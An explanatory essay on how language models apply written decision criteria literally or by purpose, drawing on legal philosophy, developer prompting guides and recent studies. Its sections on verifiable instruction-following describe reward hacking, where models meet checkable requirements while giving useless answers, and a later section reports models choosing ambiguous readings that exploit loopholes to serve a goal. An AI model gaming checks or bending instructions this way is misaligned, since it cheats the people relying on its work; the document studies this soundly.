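# How AI models read written decision criteria literally, and how to write edge cases into the criteria

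## A criterion's wording, its purpose and its edge cases

A criterion is a written condition that a case must meet for a decision to follow. Health insurers write criteria for which treatments they pay for, regulators for which accidents companies must report, and welfare offices for who receives benefits. Until recently, it was mostly people who applied these criteria. A nurse or a clerk read the criterion and the file, then judged whether the case met the criterion. Organisations increasingly give this job to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives the criterion and the facts of a case, and outputs a judgment on whether the case meets the criterion.

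Suppose, to take an invented example that is not anyone's clinical policy, that an insurer pays for a back operation only when the following is true:

> The patient has completed at least six weeks of physical therapy without improvement.

A criterion's *purpose* is the aim it serves, which here is to avoid needless surgery. Presumably some patients recover with exercise alone, and the author wanted to identify them before a surgeon operated. The *intended question* is the one the author wanted answered, something like "Has this patient given physical therapy a fair try, and has it failed?" The wording captures that question only in part, because six completed weeks are not quite the same as a fair try. A *literal reading* applies the criterion by the ordinary meaning of its words, without adjusting for its purpose.

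For most patients, the intended question and the literal one have the same answer, so the difference goes unnoticed. An *edge case* is a case where the wording gives no clear answer, or gives one its author would reject. Edge cases often expose a *gap*, a place where the criterion fails to settle a case it should settle because it lacks a term, a boundary, an exception or a *default* (an instruction for what to decide when the facts are insufficient). An *exception* is a reason not to apply a criterion to a case that its words cover. Authors state some exceptions, as in "unless a doctor has advised against it", and leave others unstated.

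### Four combinations

Philosophers and psychologists mostly study these matters with rules far simpler than an insurer's. One rule forbids shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean, and another forbids dogs in a restaurant to stop unruly pets from disturbing the customers. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) gave such rules to people and to language models. They distinguish four kinds of case, according to whether an act breaks the rule's wording and whether it defeats the rule's purpose.

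| Does the case break the wording? | Does it defeat the purpose? | No shoes | No dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Dirty boots | An unruly dog |
| No | No | Bare, clean feet | Colleagues meeting over dinner |
| Yes | No | Brand-new shoes | A blind customer's well-trained guide dog |
| No | Yes | Bare, very dirty feet | A naughty pet monkey |

A reader who follows only a criterion's wording and one who follows only its purpose will agree on every case in the top two rows and disagree on those in the bottom two. So even many correct answers on ordinary cases don't show which of the two a reader, human or machine, is following.

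### Rules that catch too much or too little

The mismatch in the bottom two rows arises because rules are general. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, whose purpose is to let only responsible drivers drive. Some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly, and some forty-year-olds do not. A rule is *over-inclusive* when its wording covers a case that its purpose gives no reason to cover, such as the careful fifteen-year-old, the new shoes or the guide dog. It is *under-inclusive* when its wording misses a case that its purpose gives reason to cover, such as the reckless forty-year-old or the monkey.

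In her review of the book in which Schauer develops this account, Judith Wagner DeCew points out that he does not regard such rules as defective. When a counterexample comes up, the rule can be kept or revised, and keeping it can be sensible. For example, checking each young driver's sense of responsibility would take much more work than checking a birth certificate.

How a decision-maker handles a counterexample depends on how much weight they give the wording. Schauer describes one kind of decision-maker who treats the rule as a transparent rule of thumb and decides by the purpose behind it. This decision-maker lets the guide dog in because it will not disturb anyone. Another kind treats the rule as "entrenched", so the wording is itself a reason to decide as it directs, even when the result does not serve the purpose. Only this second kind is following a rule in Schauer's sense. Between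 them he places a decision-maker who looks for the best result in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. He warns that all three are points on a continuum.

Admitting a guide dog despite "No dogs allowed" narrows the rule, which seems to take less authority than stretching it to keep out bears and pigs. Schauer says that whether it does depends on which official mistakes seem worse, and on how strongly one presumes that lawmakers meant to leave out whatever they left out. An insurer's list of three qualifying treatments has the same problem, because it looks the same whether its author forgot a fourth treatment or rejected it.

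### Vehicles in the park

In 1958, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the American Lon Fuller debated whether a rule's words can settle even the easy cases without help from its purpose. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids an automobile, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a "core of settled meaning" and around it a "penumbra of debatable cases". In the core a judge simply applies the rule, but in the penumbra the judge has to consider what the rule ought to cover. Hart was arguing against the American legal realists. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), he thought many of them had spent so long studying difficult appeals that they underrated how often the law is clear.

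Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* by challenging the idea of the core. He imagined that some local patriots wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. He thought we could not tell from the word "vehicle" whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra. On his account, an ordinary noisy car is an easy case because any purpose the rule might plausibly have, such as quiet or the safety of people strolling, would exclude it. We see this so quickly that we attribute the answer to the word itself.

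His second example is a statute that punishes sleeping in a railway station with a five-dollar fine. The police bring in two men. One was a passenger who had fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. The other had brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but an officer arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and freed the first would have betrayed the law. The passenger breaks only the statute's wording and the man with the blanket defeats only its purpose, so they fit the last two rows of the table.

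Schauer has good reason to prefer Fuller's station example to his truck example. One can argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, and then the rule's words and purpose don't conflict and the example loses its point. The station example avoids this problem because the snoring passenger was clearly asleep. Schauer also thinks that Fuller's examples work against Fuller's theory of language. The memorial is a puzzle only because a truck is a vehicle, whatever the rule's purpose. A memorial bed of poppies would not have raised the question, because poppies are not vehicles.

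Schauer seems right that words have meaning before anyone supplies a purpose. If they didn't, a criterion would have no literal reading, and its wording could not conflict with its aim. Fuller's observation still holds in the weaker sense that people often turn to the purpose without noticing. Hart conceded in a 1983 preface that a legal system could separate core from penumbra by purpose or intent instead of by language. This narrowed the difference between him and Fuller to whether a legal system *must* read its rules that way, as Fuller held, or merely may.

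### Why no wording foresees every case

A drafter can foresee some uncertainty. Someone who writes a rule that drivers must have their lights on after dark knows when writing it that it is vague about dusk. "Improvement" in the therapy criterion is vague in the same way, because it doesn't settle whether a patient whose pain has gone from eight out of ten to seven has improved. Specifying how many points the pain must fall would fix this. A few rules are vague throughout. Schauer mentions a Montana law under which the only speed limit was a requirement to drive in a "reasonable" and "prudent" way, which a court struck down in 1998.

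In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a different sort of uncertainty, which he called *open texture*. His example, quoted by Shapiro and Roberts (2019) in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, is a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Nothing people have so far said or done with the word "gold" decides whether this substance is gold. Waismann claimed that more accurate rules can remove vagueness but not open texture, because nobody knows beforehand where the doubt will arise.

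Gold is a contested case because many philosophers think that words for natural substances refer to whatever science discovers the substance to be. Shapiro and Roberts find the idea more obviously right for words like "car" and "house", and they borrow the example of "mother" from a dictionary of philosophy. The word caused no trouble until technology made it possible for one woman to supply the ovum, another to carry the foetus and a third to raise the child. Until then, people had used it on the assumption that these were the same person. Once such a case turns up, people can easily resolve it by deciding it one way or the other, letting the word take on two senses, or coining a term such as "gestational mother". They could hardly have done so before anyone had thought of the case.

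Hart (1961) applied the idea to rules in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, and gave two reasons why drafters cannot provide for everything. The first is ignorance of fact, since drafters do not know what combinations of circumstances the future will bring. The second is what he called indeterminacy of aim. Suppose lawmakers ban vehicles from a park because they have decided that peace and quiet matter more than cars and buses. Then a child arrives with an electric toy motor-car. The lawmakers never weighed quiet against the child's pleasure, so their intentions do not settle the case, and whoever decides it has to choose between the two.

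A drafter can fix a definition and apply it whatever happens. Hart allowed that this makes decisions more predictable, but it also settles "in the dark" cases that nobody has yet seen. He thought this drawback was more serious in some areas than in others. A rule against killing works well because few circumstances outweigh a life, and those few, such as self-defence, are easy to name as exceptions. "Reasonable care" covers situations too varied for any list of precautions. It is therefore a fairly weak claim that any wording will eventually fail to fit some case. The claim leaves open how many such cases will arise and how soon, which depends on the subject and the drafter.

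### What a listener adds to the words

People routinely understand incomplete wording in conversation, and *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the standard account of how they do it. A driver standing by a stopped car tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and she answers that there is a garage round the corner. The driver takes her to mean that the garage is probably open and selling petrol, although she has not said so. Grice called such an unspoken addition an *implicature* and distinguished it from what the speaker *said*, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words.

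The driver can work it out because he assumes that she is cooperating. Grice's Cooperative Principle is that speakers fit their contributions to the accepted purpose of the exchange. Under its more specific maxims, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more, say what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. The driver reasons roughly like this: She has said that there is a garage, and I have no reason to think she has stopped cooperating. Her remark would be irrelevant unless she thought the garage might be open. She knows that I can see this and has done nothing to stop me from thinking it, so she means me to think it. A speaker can also cancel an implicature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains. If the passer-by adds that she doesn't know whether the garage is open, she withdraws the suggestion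 without contradicting herself.

A human reader can treat the therapy criterion in the same way. Nobody would ask for six weeks of therapy without caring whether the patient attended, so the reader assumes regular attendance even though the criterion doesn't mention it. Adding "however few sessions the patient attended" to the criterion would cancel that assumption.

But the reader of a criterion has less to go on than the driver. For Grice, working out an implicature takes the words, the Cooperative Principle, the context and background knowledge, and both parties must have all of these and know that they do. A coverage policy's author writes for strangers, who may not know why the criterion exists and cannot ask. Grice also accepted that an implicature can be indeterminate when several explanations would make sense of what the speaker said. The therapy criterion implies regular attendance,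 but the reader can't tell whether that means once a week or three times. And if the author never formed a view on a case, as with the toy car, the reader cannot infer one from the criterion.

### Five patients

Five patients apply for the back operation.

| Patient | What happened | What the wording yields | What the author probably wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finished six weeks, no gain | Met | Met |
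| B | Stopped at week four because therapy was doing harm | Not met | No refusal on this ground |
| C | Attended two sessions in six weeks, no gain | Arguably met | Not met |
| D | The record reports therapy without improvement but has no dates | No answer | Someone to find out the dates |
| E | Did six weeks at home by video, no gain | Unclear | Probably met |

Patient A is the case the author had in mind. Patient B is harder, even though the wording clearly excludes someone who has had four weeks of therapy instead of six. Therapy has made B worse, and it is hard to believe that the author wanted B to go through two more weeks of harm before having an operation. (The author might have wanted B to try some other treatment first, but the criterion doesn't address that.) The criterion lacks an exception for patients like B. This makes it under-inclusive as a rule for approving operations,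 because it misses someone it should cover, and over-inclusive as a rule for refusing them, because it excludes someone it should let through. So the idea that narrowing a rule takes less authority than widening it gives no clear guidance about B.

In C's case, "six weeks of physical therapy" can mean a length of time or an amount of treatment. A literal reader who counts calendar time would conclude that C has completed the six weeks without improving. Another could object that two sessions do not add up to six weeks of therapy. Two sessions are clearly not the fair try the criterion is meant to require, but the criterion doesn't set a minimum number of sessions.

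The term in D's case is clear enough, but the file is missing a fact. E's file has all the facts, and the doubt is about the term "physical therapy". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to keep questions of meaning properly apart from questions of knowledge, and these two cases show why the separation is useful in practice. No definition would help D, so the criterion needs a default (refuse, approve or ask) for when the file lacks a fact.

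E's case might be easy to decide. Schauer notes that a term can have a plain meaning within a profession even where ordinary usage is unsettled. If physical therapists routinely count supervised video sessions as physical therapy, the wording covers E. If they have no settled usage, the purpose favours counting the sessions, provided E did the same exercises under the same supervision. An author who worried about whether anyone could verify what happens in a patient's home might still not count them. If the author wrote the criterion before video therapy existed and never considered it, there is no earlier intention to recover, so somebody has to decide whether video counts, either when redrafting the criterion or when E's file arrives.

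## Why models answer the question as written

A model that turns down patient B because four weeks is less than six has answered the question the insurer wrote. It might do so because of how its developer trained it, how little it knows about the insurer's usual practice, how much reasoning its settings allow, or whether the answer form leaves room to express doubt. Developers have documented the effects of training and reasoning settings for some of their models, mostly in guides for programmers that contain no measurements. The other two causes are largely inferred.

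### What developers say about training

In its 2025 guide to writing prompts (the instructions and material a user gives a model) for GPT-4.1, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model to follow instructions "more closely and more literally" than earlier models, which had inferred more freely what users wanted. It warned that prompts that worked on other models might not work on this one, because GPT-4.1 was less likely to infer unstated rules. OpenAI thought one firm sentence stating the desired behaviour would usually fix this.

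Anthropic described a similar change in its Claude 4 models the same year. It had trained them to follow instructions more precisely, and customers who liked it when older models did more than they asked might now have to request the extra work. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the model takes instructions literally where previous models read them loosely or skipped parts. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, a tutorial for ordinary users, gives "be brief" and "skip the obvious parts" as examples of instructions the new model may follow more precisely.

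Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, also from 2026, gives the most detailed description. According to this guide, Opus 4.8 reads prompts literally, "particularly at lower effort levels", where *effort* is a setting for how much work the model puts into an answer. It doesn't carry an instruction over from one item to the next or infer requests that the user didn't make. Someone who wants a format throughout a document has to write "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one". Similarly, an insurer that tells the model to count video sessions under its first criterion shouldn't expect the model to count them under its second. Anthropic presents this literal reading mostly as an advantage, because it makes automated systems more predictable. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, written for a model from June 2026, repeats the passage almost word for word.

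Not every new model is more literal than the last. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, also from June 2026, describes a model that needs less spelled out. A short instruction to be brief works as well as a list of every wordy habit to avoid, and instructions written for older models are often prescriptive enough to make its results worse. The model also does better when the user explains the reason for a request. Occasionally it does something close to the opposite of literal reading and takes actions nobody asked for, such as drafting an email.

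The guides current in December 2026 don't settle how literally the newest models follow instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists literal instruction following as a distinctive trait of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 but not of Claude Fable 5.2. The omission may mean that Fable 5.2 is less literal, or that the trait no longer sets it apart from its predecessors. The page still advises users to ask explicitly for anything beyond the strict task, and warns that "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes produce suggestions when the user wanted the model to make the changes.

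According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, GPT-6.2 Astra may instead propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and carry on. This is sensible for writing software, but an insurer might well prefer that the model wait, since a patient may not be able to reverse the consequences of a refusal.

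These statements are good evidence about the cause because they come from the companies that trained the models. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-4.1 to be more literal. Anthropic says that it trained for precision and that several of its models read literally, but it doesn't explicitly link the two. Neither company reports in its guides how often a model reads a decision criterion literally when the person who wrote it meant something else.

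### A better bug-finder that reports fewer bugs

A model can look worse because it follows an instruction more faithfully. Anthropic's guide to Opus 4.8 gives an example from code review. Software teams often tell a model to "only report high-severity issues" to avoid trivial reports, then measure its *recall*, the share of the real bugs that it reports. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 finds bugs better than earlier models but might score lower on recall with a prompt like this. The model may investigate the code just as thoroughly and identify the bugs, but leave out those it judges to be below the stated bar.

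Anthropic gives no figures, so the following ones are invented. Suppose a program has 40 bugs, of which 10 are severe.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs found | 24 | 32 |
| Real bugs reported | 20 | 9, all severe |
| False alarms reported | 5 | 1 |
| Recall | 50% | 22.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 90% |

The newer model found eight more bugs and reported eleven fewer. Whether this is a failure depends on what the team wanted. If it wanted only the severe bugs, the newer model did well, and the team should stop counting the other thirty against it. But perhaps the team wrote the instruction because an earlier model kept flagging spacing and variable names. In that case, the team meant something like "Which bugs are worth fixing?", but its wording covered far fewer bugs. Nobody noticed, because the older model mostly ignored the instruction. A mistake like this can go undetected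 for years, until someone applies the criterion as written.

Anthropic recommends asking for every issue, with a severity and confidence level for each, and filtering the list in a separate step. A team that wants the model to do the filtering should replace "important" with a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could cause "incorrect behavior, a test failure, or a misleading result". Anthropic offers the model's literal reading of the prompt as a likely explanation for a drop in recall, not as an experimental result. A team could check it by running the original and revised prompts on code whose bugs it already knows.

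### How developers score instruction following

The guides don't describe the training, but published research suggests one way it could favour the letter of an instruction. Having people judge whether a response does what a user wanted is expensive, so researchers built tests such as IFEval and IFBench, which add requirements that a program can check, such as including a certain word or staying under a certain length. The program doesn't check whether the response answers the request.

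In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured what these tests don't. They gave leading models the requests from IFBench with and without the added requirement, and had three strong models rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was given only the request and wrote a full explanation, which was rated 9.33. When it also had to include exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". That response was rated 2.00, but the program gave it full credit. Models that met more of the requirements tended to give worse answers. Even so, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis and several developers' technical reports use only the program's score to measure instruction following.

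Developers can also use such a program for training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many responses, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward is the fraction of requirements met, it covers only part of what the user asked for. Yoon and colleagues show this with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, added requirements $c$ and a response $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\, p(y \mid x).$$

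The factor $p(c \mid y, x)$ is high when the response meets the requirements, and $p(y \mid x)$ is high when the response is a likely answer to the request without them. The checking program replaces the first factor and leaves out the second.

Yoon and colleagues then trained small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on this reward in five configurations. On average, the models' score for meeting requirements rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the quality of their answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. On three broader tests of instruction following, the trained models beat the originals in only 14 of 45 comparisons.

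Their remedy adds a bonus if the response is about as likely, given the request alone, as what the original model would have written. It withholds the reward from responses that are more likely than that, because models otherwise learn to repeat predictable phrases. With this change, the requirement score still rose, to 34.64, and quality held at 4.59. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) takes a more direct approach by having a model extract the intent behind the instruction and judge whether the response fulfils it. It gives a reward only if the response passes both this judgment and the ordinary checks.

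So checkable requirements reward compliance with the letter of an instruction, or at least with the part a program can check. This isn't quite literal reading, because a literal reader of the whole prompt would have seen that it also asked for an explanation. The experiments don't establish that the same kind of reward makes a large commercial model refuse patient B. They used small models and no decision criteria, and the developers' guides do not describe the rewards behind GPT-4.1 or Opus 4.8.

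### What an experienced reviewer knows

Anthropic compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who knows little about the organisation's norms and workflows. The company suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who is unfamiliar with the task, because if it would confuse them, it will confuse Claude too.

A nurse who has reviewed back operations for ten years knows a lot that the therapy criterion leaves out. She may know that the insurer's doctors expect about two sessions a week, that they always waive the rule when therapy does harm, and that she should phone the clinic when a date is missing. A model may know more medicine than she does, but it can't know one insurer's habits unless somebody writes them down. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls such missing information "unknowns" and says that the model has to make its best guess about what the user wants each time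 it encounters one.

Stating the purpose should make these guesses better. One of Anthropic's examples starts with the instruction "NEVER use ellipses". The improved version explains that text-to-speech software will read the response aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. A model given this reason can generalise from it, perhaps by avoiding other symbols the software can't pronounce. Anthropic has given this advice since its Claude 4 guide but hasn't reported how much it helps.

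Not knowing the purpose can't be the whole explanation, however. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models represent a sender's goal more reliably than they act on it. The experimenters looked for the goal in a model's internal activity and compared it with the response. The goal was often represented even when the response addressed only the literal message. The gap varied between models, and some showed none for the goal tested.

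In patient B's case, the model may be missing a different part of the nurse's experience. That an insurer would not want therapy to go on harming someone can be inferred without inside knowledge, but the model may lack information about whether this insurer lets reviewers depart from the wording. Reviewers learn that from colleagues and from seeing which of their decisions a supervisor overturns.

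### Whether more reasoning helps

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can limit its length. According to Anthropic's guides to Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, both models are most literal at low effort, and at low and medium effort they keep to what the user asked. If a model reasons too shallowly about a complex problem, Anthropic advises raising the effort rather than rewording the prompt. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that models read literally because they haven't reasoned for long enough.

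By contrast, *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 30 of 40 open models became more literal about "some", "or" or both with full reasoning. "Some boys play" normally implies that not all of them do, although strictly the sentence is true if they all play. Models had to say whether the speaker of such a sentence believes that not all boys play, and only the amount of reasoning varied for each model. With full reasoning, the share of answers that followed the everyday meaning of "some" fell by 51.3 percentage points in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. In GPT-5 it fell by 20.6 points between minimal and high effort.

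Kou and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer. Models tended to accept the everyday meaning early in their reasoning and reject it later. In the smaller Qwen3-8B, a budget of 128 tokens (word fragments) raised the everyday reading of "some" by 37.2 points compared with no reasoning, while 1,024 tokens lowered it by 21.8.

The same models got better at inferences that depend on context. If someone answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves", the listener has to work out that this means no. On one set of indirect answers, reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points. Some models moved against the trend, including DeepSeek-V4, which became less literal about "some" when it reasoned.

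These results are compatible with Anthropic's description because "literal" has a different meaning in each. Anthropic means that the model doesn't extend an instruction or guess at unstated requests, while Kou and colleagues mean that it takes a logical word in its minimal sense, which is often what a criterion needs. If a policy requires "physical therapy or injections", the insurer surely doesn't want to turn away a patient who has tried both. Patient B's case depends on context, so the results on indirect answers give some reason to think more reasoning would help there. But this experiment didn't involve applying a rule to a case. Low effort is a documented cause of literal reading in two Claude models, which isn't enough to assume the same of models in general.

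### Answer forms with no room for doubt

An organisation that processes thousands of cases usually wants answers that a computer can sort. For this kind of task, Anthropic recommends giving the model a fixed list of valid labels. If the labels are "met" and "not met", patient D's file will get one of them, even though the file has no dates and nobody can tell which is correct. GPT-6.2 tends to propose a step and wait, which would be useful here, but it can't do that if it has to answer with one of the two labels.

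This much follows from how such forms work, but it is less clear that they make models more literal, since a model that has to guess could guess in either direction. Kou and colleagues repeated their experiment with three options in place of yes and no. For Qwen3-8B, the shift towards the literal reading of "some" was about as large as before. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it shrank from 30.8 points to 1.1. With more effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less literal when it answered yes or no, but slightly more literal when it had three options. The wording of the question also changed, from what the speaker believes to what follows from the sentence, so the number of options may not be responsible for these differences.

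The more certain harm is that a two-label form hides the reason for an answer. The label is "not met" whether the patient quit out of boredom after a week, stopped at week four because therapy was harming them, or has a date missing from their file. A reviewer who sees only the label can't identify the cases where the literal answer was probably wrong.

### Choosing the convenient reading

A model can also answer a different question from the one intended because another reading suits a goal it has been pursuing. From the outside, this looks like literal reading. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) studied this behavior in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* by giving models a goal and then an ambiguous request that conflicted with it.

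In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, a model controlled a stock of objects such as gold rings or pencils. Its instructions were to keep as many as possible but to hand objects over on request. A user then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one even from a stock of 10,000. Raising or lowering the price of the objects made no clear difference. When the researchers left out the goal of keeping objects and asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one, both models answered "more than one" every time.

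This shows that the models could predict what the user wanted, but it doesn't fully separate convenience from literalness. "Some" can strictly mean "at least one", so a literal reader told to keep as many rings as possible would also hand over just one.

Their card game is a better test. A rule might award 10 points if a card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. A black, heart-shaped card with an H on it earns 10 points if the reader groups "diamond-shaped and white" together, and 90 if the reader groups "white or has an H". The model's instructions were to get as many points as it could. Each rule also appeared in a second version with the two point values swapped. On a scale from 0 (always choosing the reading worth fewer points) to 100 (always choosing the one worth more), a model that always grouped the words the same way would average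 50, as would one that guessed.

| Model | Score on ambiguous rules | Correct when the rule was unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.8 | 93.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.7 | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 99.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 54.0 | 97.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.4 | 94.2% |

Every model except Llama scored above 50 by more than chance would explain. In its written reasoning for one card, for example, Claude worked out that the card earned 10 points, then looked for a valid interpretation that would give 90, and chose that one because the prompt asked for the maximum. Choi and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. Llama, which had given away few rings, showed no clear sign of changing its interpretation to suit the payoff. The card rules may have been too complicated for it, or its behaviour with the rings may have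 been closer to literal reading than to opportunism.

The results from a similar game about tax are harder to interpret. Models tended to choose the reading with the lower tax, but many also predicted that the government would prefer the client to pay less. Some cited the Laffer curve, the idea that high tax rates can reduce revenue. If a model expects the government to prefer less tax, choosing the lower tax isn't an attempt to exploit a loophole against the government's wishes.

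A third experiment used 36 short stories from earlier research with people. In one, someone asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the model chooses between filling it, adding a single sheet and refusing. The models that had given away single objects also tended to choose the single sheet. Their choices did not consistently depend on whether the request came from a boss, an equal or a subordinate, although people's choices do. Some small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length, had mostly been generous with the rings but took loopholes in the stories. Choi and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format may be responsible, because it leads the model to analyse each option in turn.

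Swapping the payoffs suggests a way to tell whether a model is reading literally or choosing the reading that suits its goal. A model that reads literally gives the same answer whoever benefits. An insurer could give the model patient E's file twice, once with an instruction to control costs and once with an instruction to clear the backlog of approvals. If the model counts the video sessions as physical therapy only the second time, it is choosing its reading to suit the goal. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. In the ring and card experiments, the prompt supplied the goal, so the results don't show that models look for loopholes when nobody has given them a reason to.

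### Misreading the text

A model can also give a wrong answer by misapplying the criterion as written. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) distinguishes doing the wrong task from doing the right task badly. If someone asks "Who designed this building?", the reply "an architect" answers a different question from the one they meant, while the name of the wrong architect is a failed attempt to answer the right one. Similarly, a model that refuses patient B because four weeks is less than six is doing the wrong task, while one that refuses patient A because it overlooked the last two weeks of the record is doing the right task badly, and rewriting the criterion would not help patient A.

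*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, found that models also often misread a text by giving a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the wording. They overlooked changes of tense and alterations to well-known passages. One question was about the reply "Drop the lore man", addressed to someone who has just promised a lot of backstory. The reply could mean "tell me" or "leave it out", and the ideal answer kept both possibilities open. Google's Gemini mentioned the alternative meaning of "drop" but then dismissed it.

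With decision criteria, this kind of mistake can be hard to spot because it sometimes produces the right result. Suppose a model has seen many therapy criteria with an exception for patients whom therapy harms. It might approve patient B by reading that exception into a criterion that doesn't contain it. The insurer would probably be pleased with the decision, but the model would also approve B if the insurer had considered the exception and rejected it.

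## How models weigh wording against purpose

Nunes and colleagues tested thirteen language models in five experiments, using short stories about rules such as "no dogs". Whether an act defeated a rule's purpose affected every model's answers, so none of them read the rules purely literally. The wording usually had a larger effect than the purpose, as it also did for people.

### Four rules and sixteen stories

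The first experiment used rules against dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes in an apartment and shooting wild animals. Each rule had a stated purpose and four stories. The participants, 115 people and four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2), rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person in each story had broken the rule. Some saw stories previously published by psychologists, and others saw new stories that Nunes and colleagues wrote to match them. In the new version of the restaurant rule, a notice says "Dogs are forbidden", and the rule's purpose is to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers.

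| Who comes in | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicky, with her noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis, who has a disability, with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Paula, with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Josh and Lara, having lunch without an animal | No | No |

The effect of the wording is how many points ratings rose when an act broke the wording, and the effect of the purpose is how many points they rose when an act defeated the purpose.

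| | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of wording on people | 3.08 | 2.78 |
| Effect of wording on the four models | 3.36 to 4.20 | 2.63 to 3.55 |
| Effect of purpose on the four models | 1.70 to 2.60 | 2.42 to 3.20 |

The models can't have memorised answers to the new stories, which didn't exist when their training data ended. The researchers had matched the two sets closely and predicted that people would treat them alike, but people gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories, and all four models shifted in the same direction. It is hard to see how memorised answers could produce this shift. This is also a little worrying for anyone who summarises cases for a model, because two descriptions meant to be equivalent led to measurably different readings.

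On the published stories, the wording affected every model more than it affected people. This may not mean the models were more literal, because models' answers vary less than people's. Nunes and colleagues think this lower variation partly explains why earlier studies also found larger effects in models. They tried to correct for it by adjusting each model's *temperature*, which controls how random its output is, but models still gave some stories the same rating every time. An insurer that replaces ten reviewers with one model therefore loses the disagreements that might have shown it which cases were debatable.

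The second experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3, which are smaller, cheaper models of the kind that organisations are likely to run on large numbers of cases. The researchers varied the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's material) and reversed the rating scale. These changes altered the size of the effects, but wording still had a larger effect (between 1.75 and 2.72) than purpose (between 0.8 and 1.19).

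The ratings from these models also correlated with people's, with a median of 0.91 where 1 would be a perfect match. That sounds like strong evidence that the models weigh purpose as people do, but a reader who ignored purpose altogether would score well too. Suppose that breaking the wording adds three points to people's average rating and defeating the purpose adds two. Since the four kinds of story are equally common, someone who looked only at the wording would correlate with people at

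$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.83.$$

Even the lowest correlation in the experiment, for GPT-5 Mini, was 0.78, so the separate effects of wording and purpose are more informative than the correlations.

### People favour the wording too

Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found that people in 15 countries mostly relied on a rule's wording over its purpose, though how strongly they did so varied a lot between countries. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople. So a model that favors wording over purpose isn't necessarily unusual.

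Experts can also disagree about how literally to read a real eligibility criterion. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of Roderick Jones, an Australian who applied for Irish citizenship. The law required a year of "continuous residence" immediately before the application. In 2019 the High Court took this to mean unbroken physical presence, so a single day trip abroad would disqualify an applicant. The Court of Appeal called that reading "overly literal" and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel.

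When people depart from a rule's wording, they may not be thinking about what its author wanted. In one experiment, Flanagan and colleagues gave 127 law students rules with either a good or a bad purpose. For example, a nuclear power plant restricts its control room to "trained personnel only", either to prevent accidents or to hide inhumane research on radiation. The students' ratings rose by 2.02 points out of 7 when a person's behaviour defeated a good purpose, but by only 0.35, which could be chance, when it defeated a bad one. The students' disapproval of the behaviour accounted for the difference.

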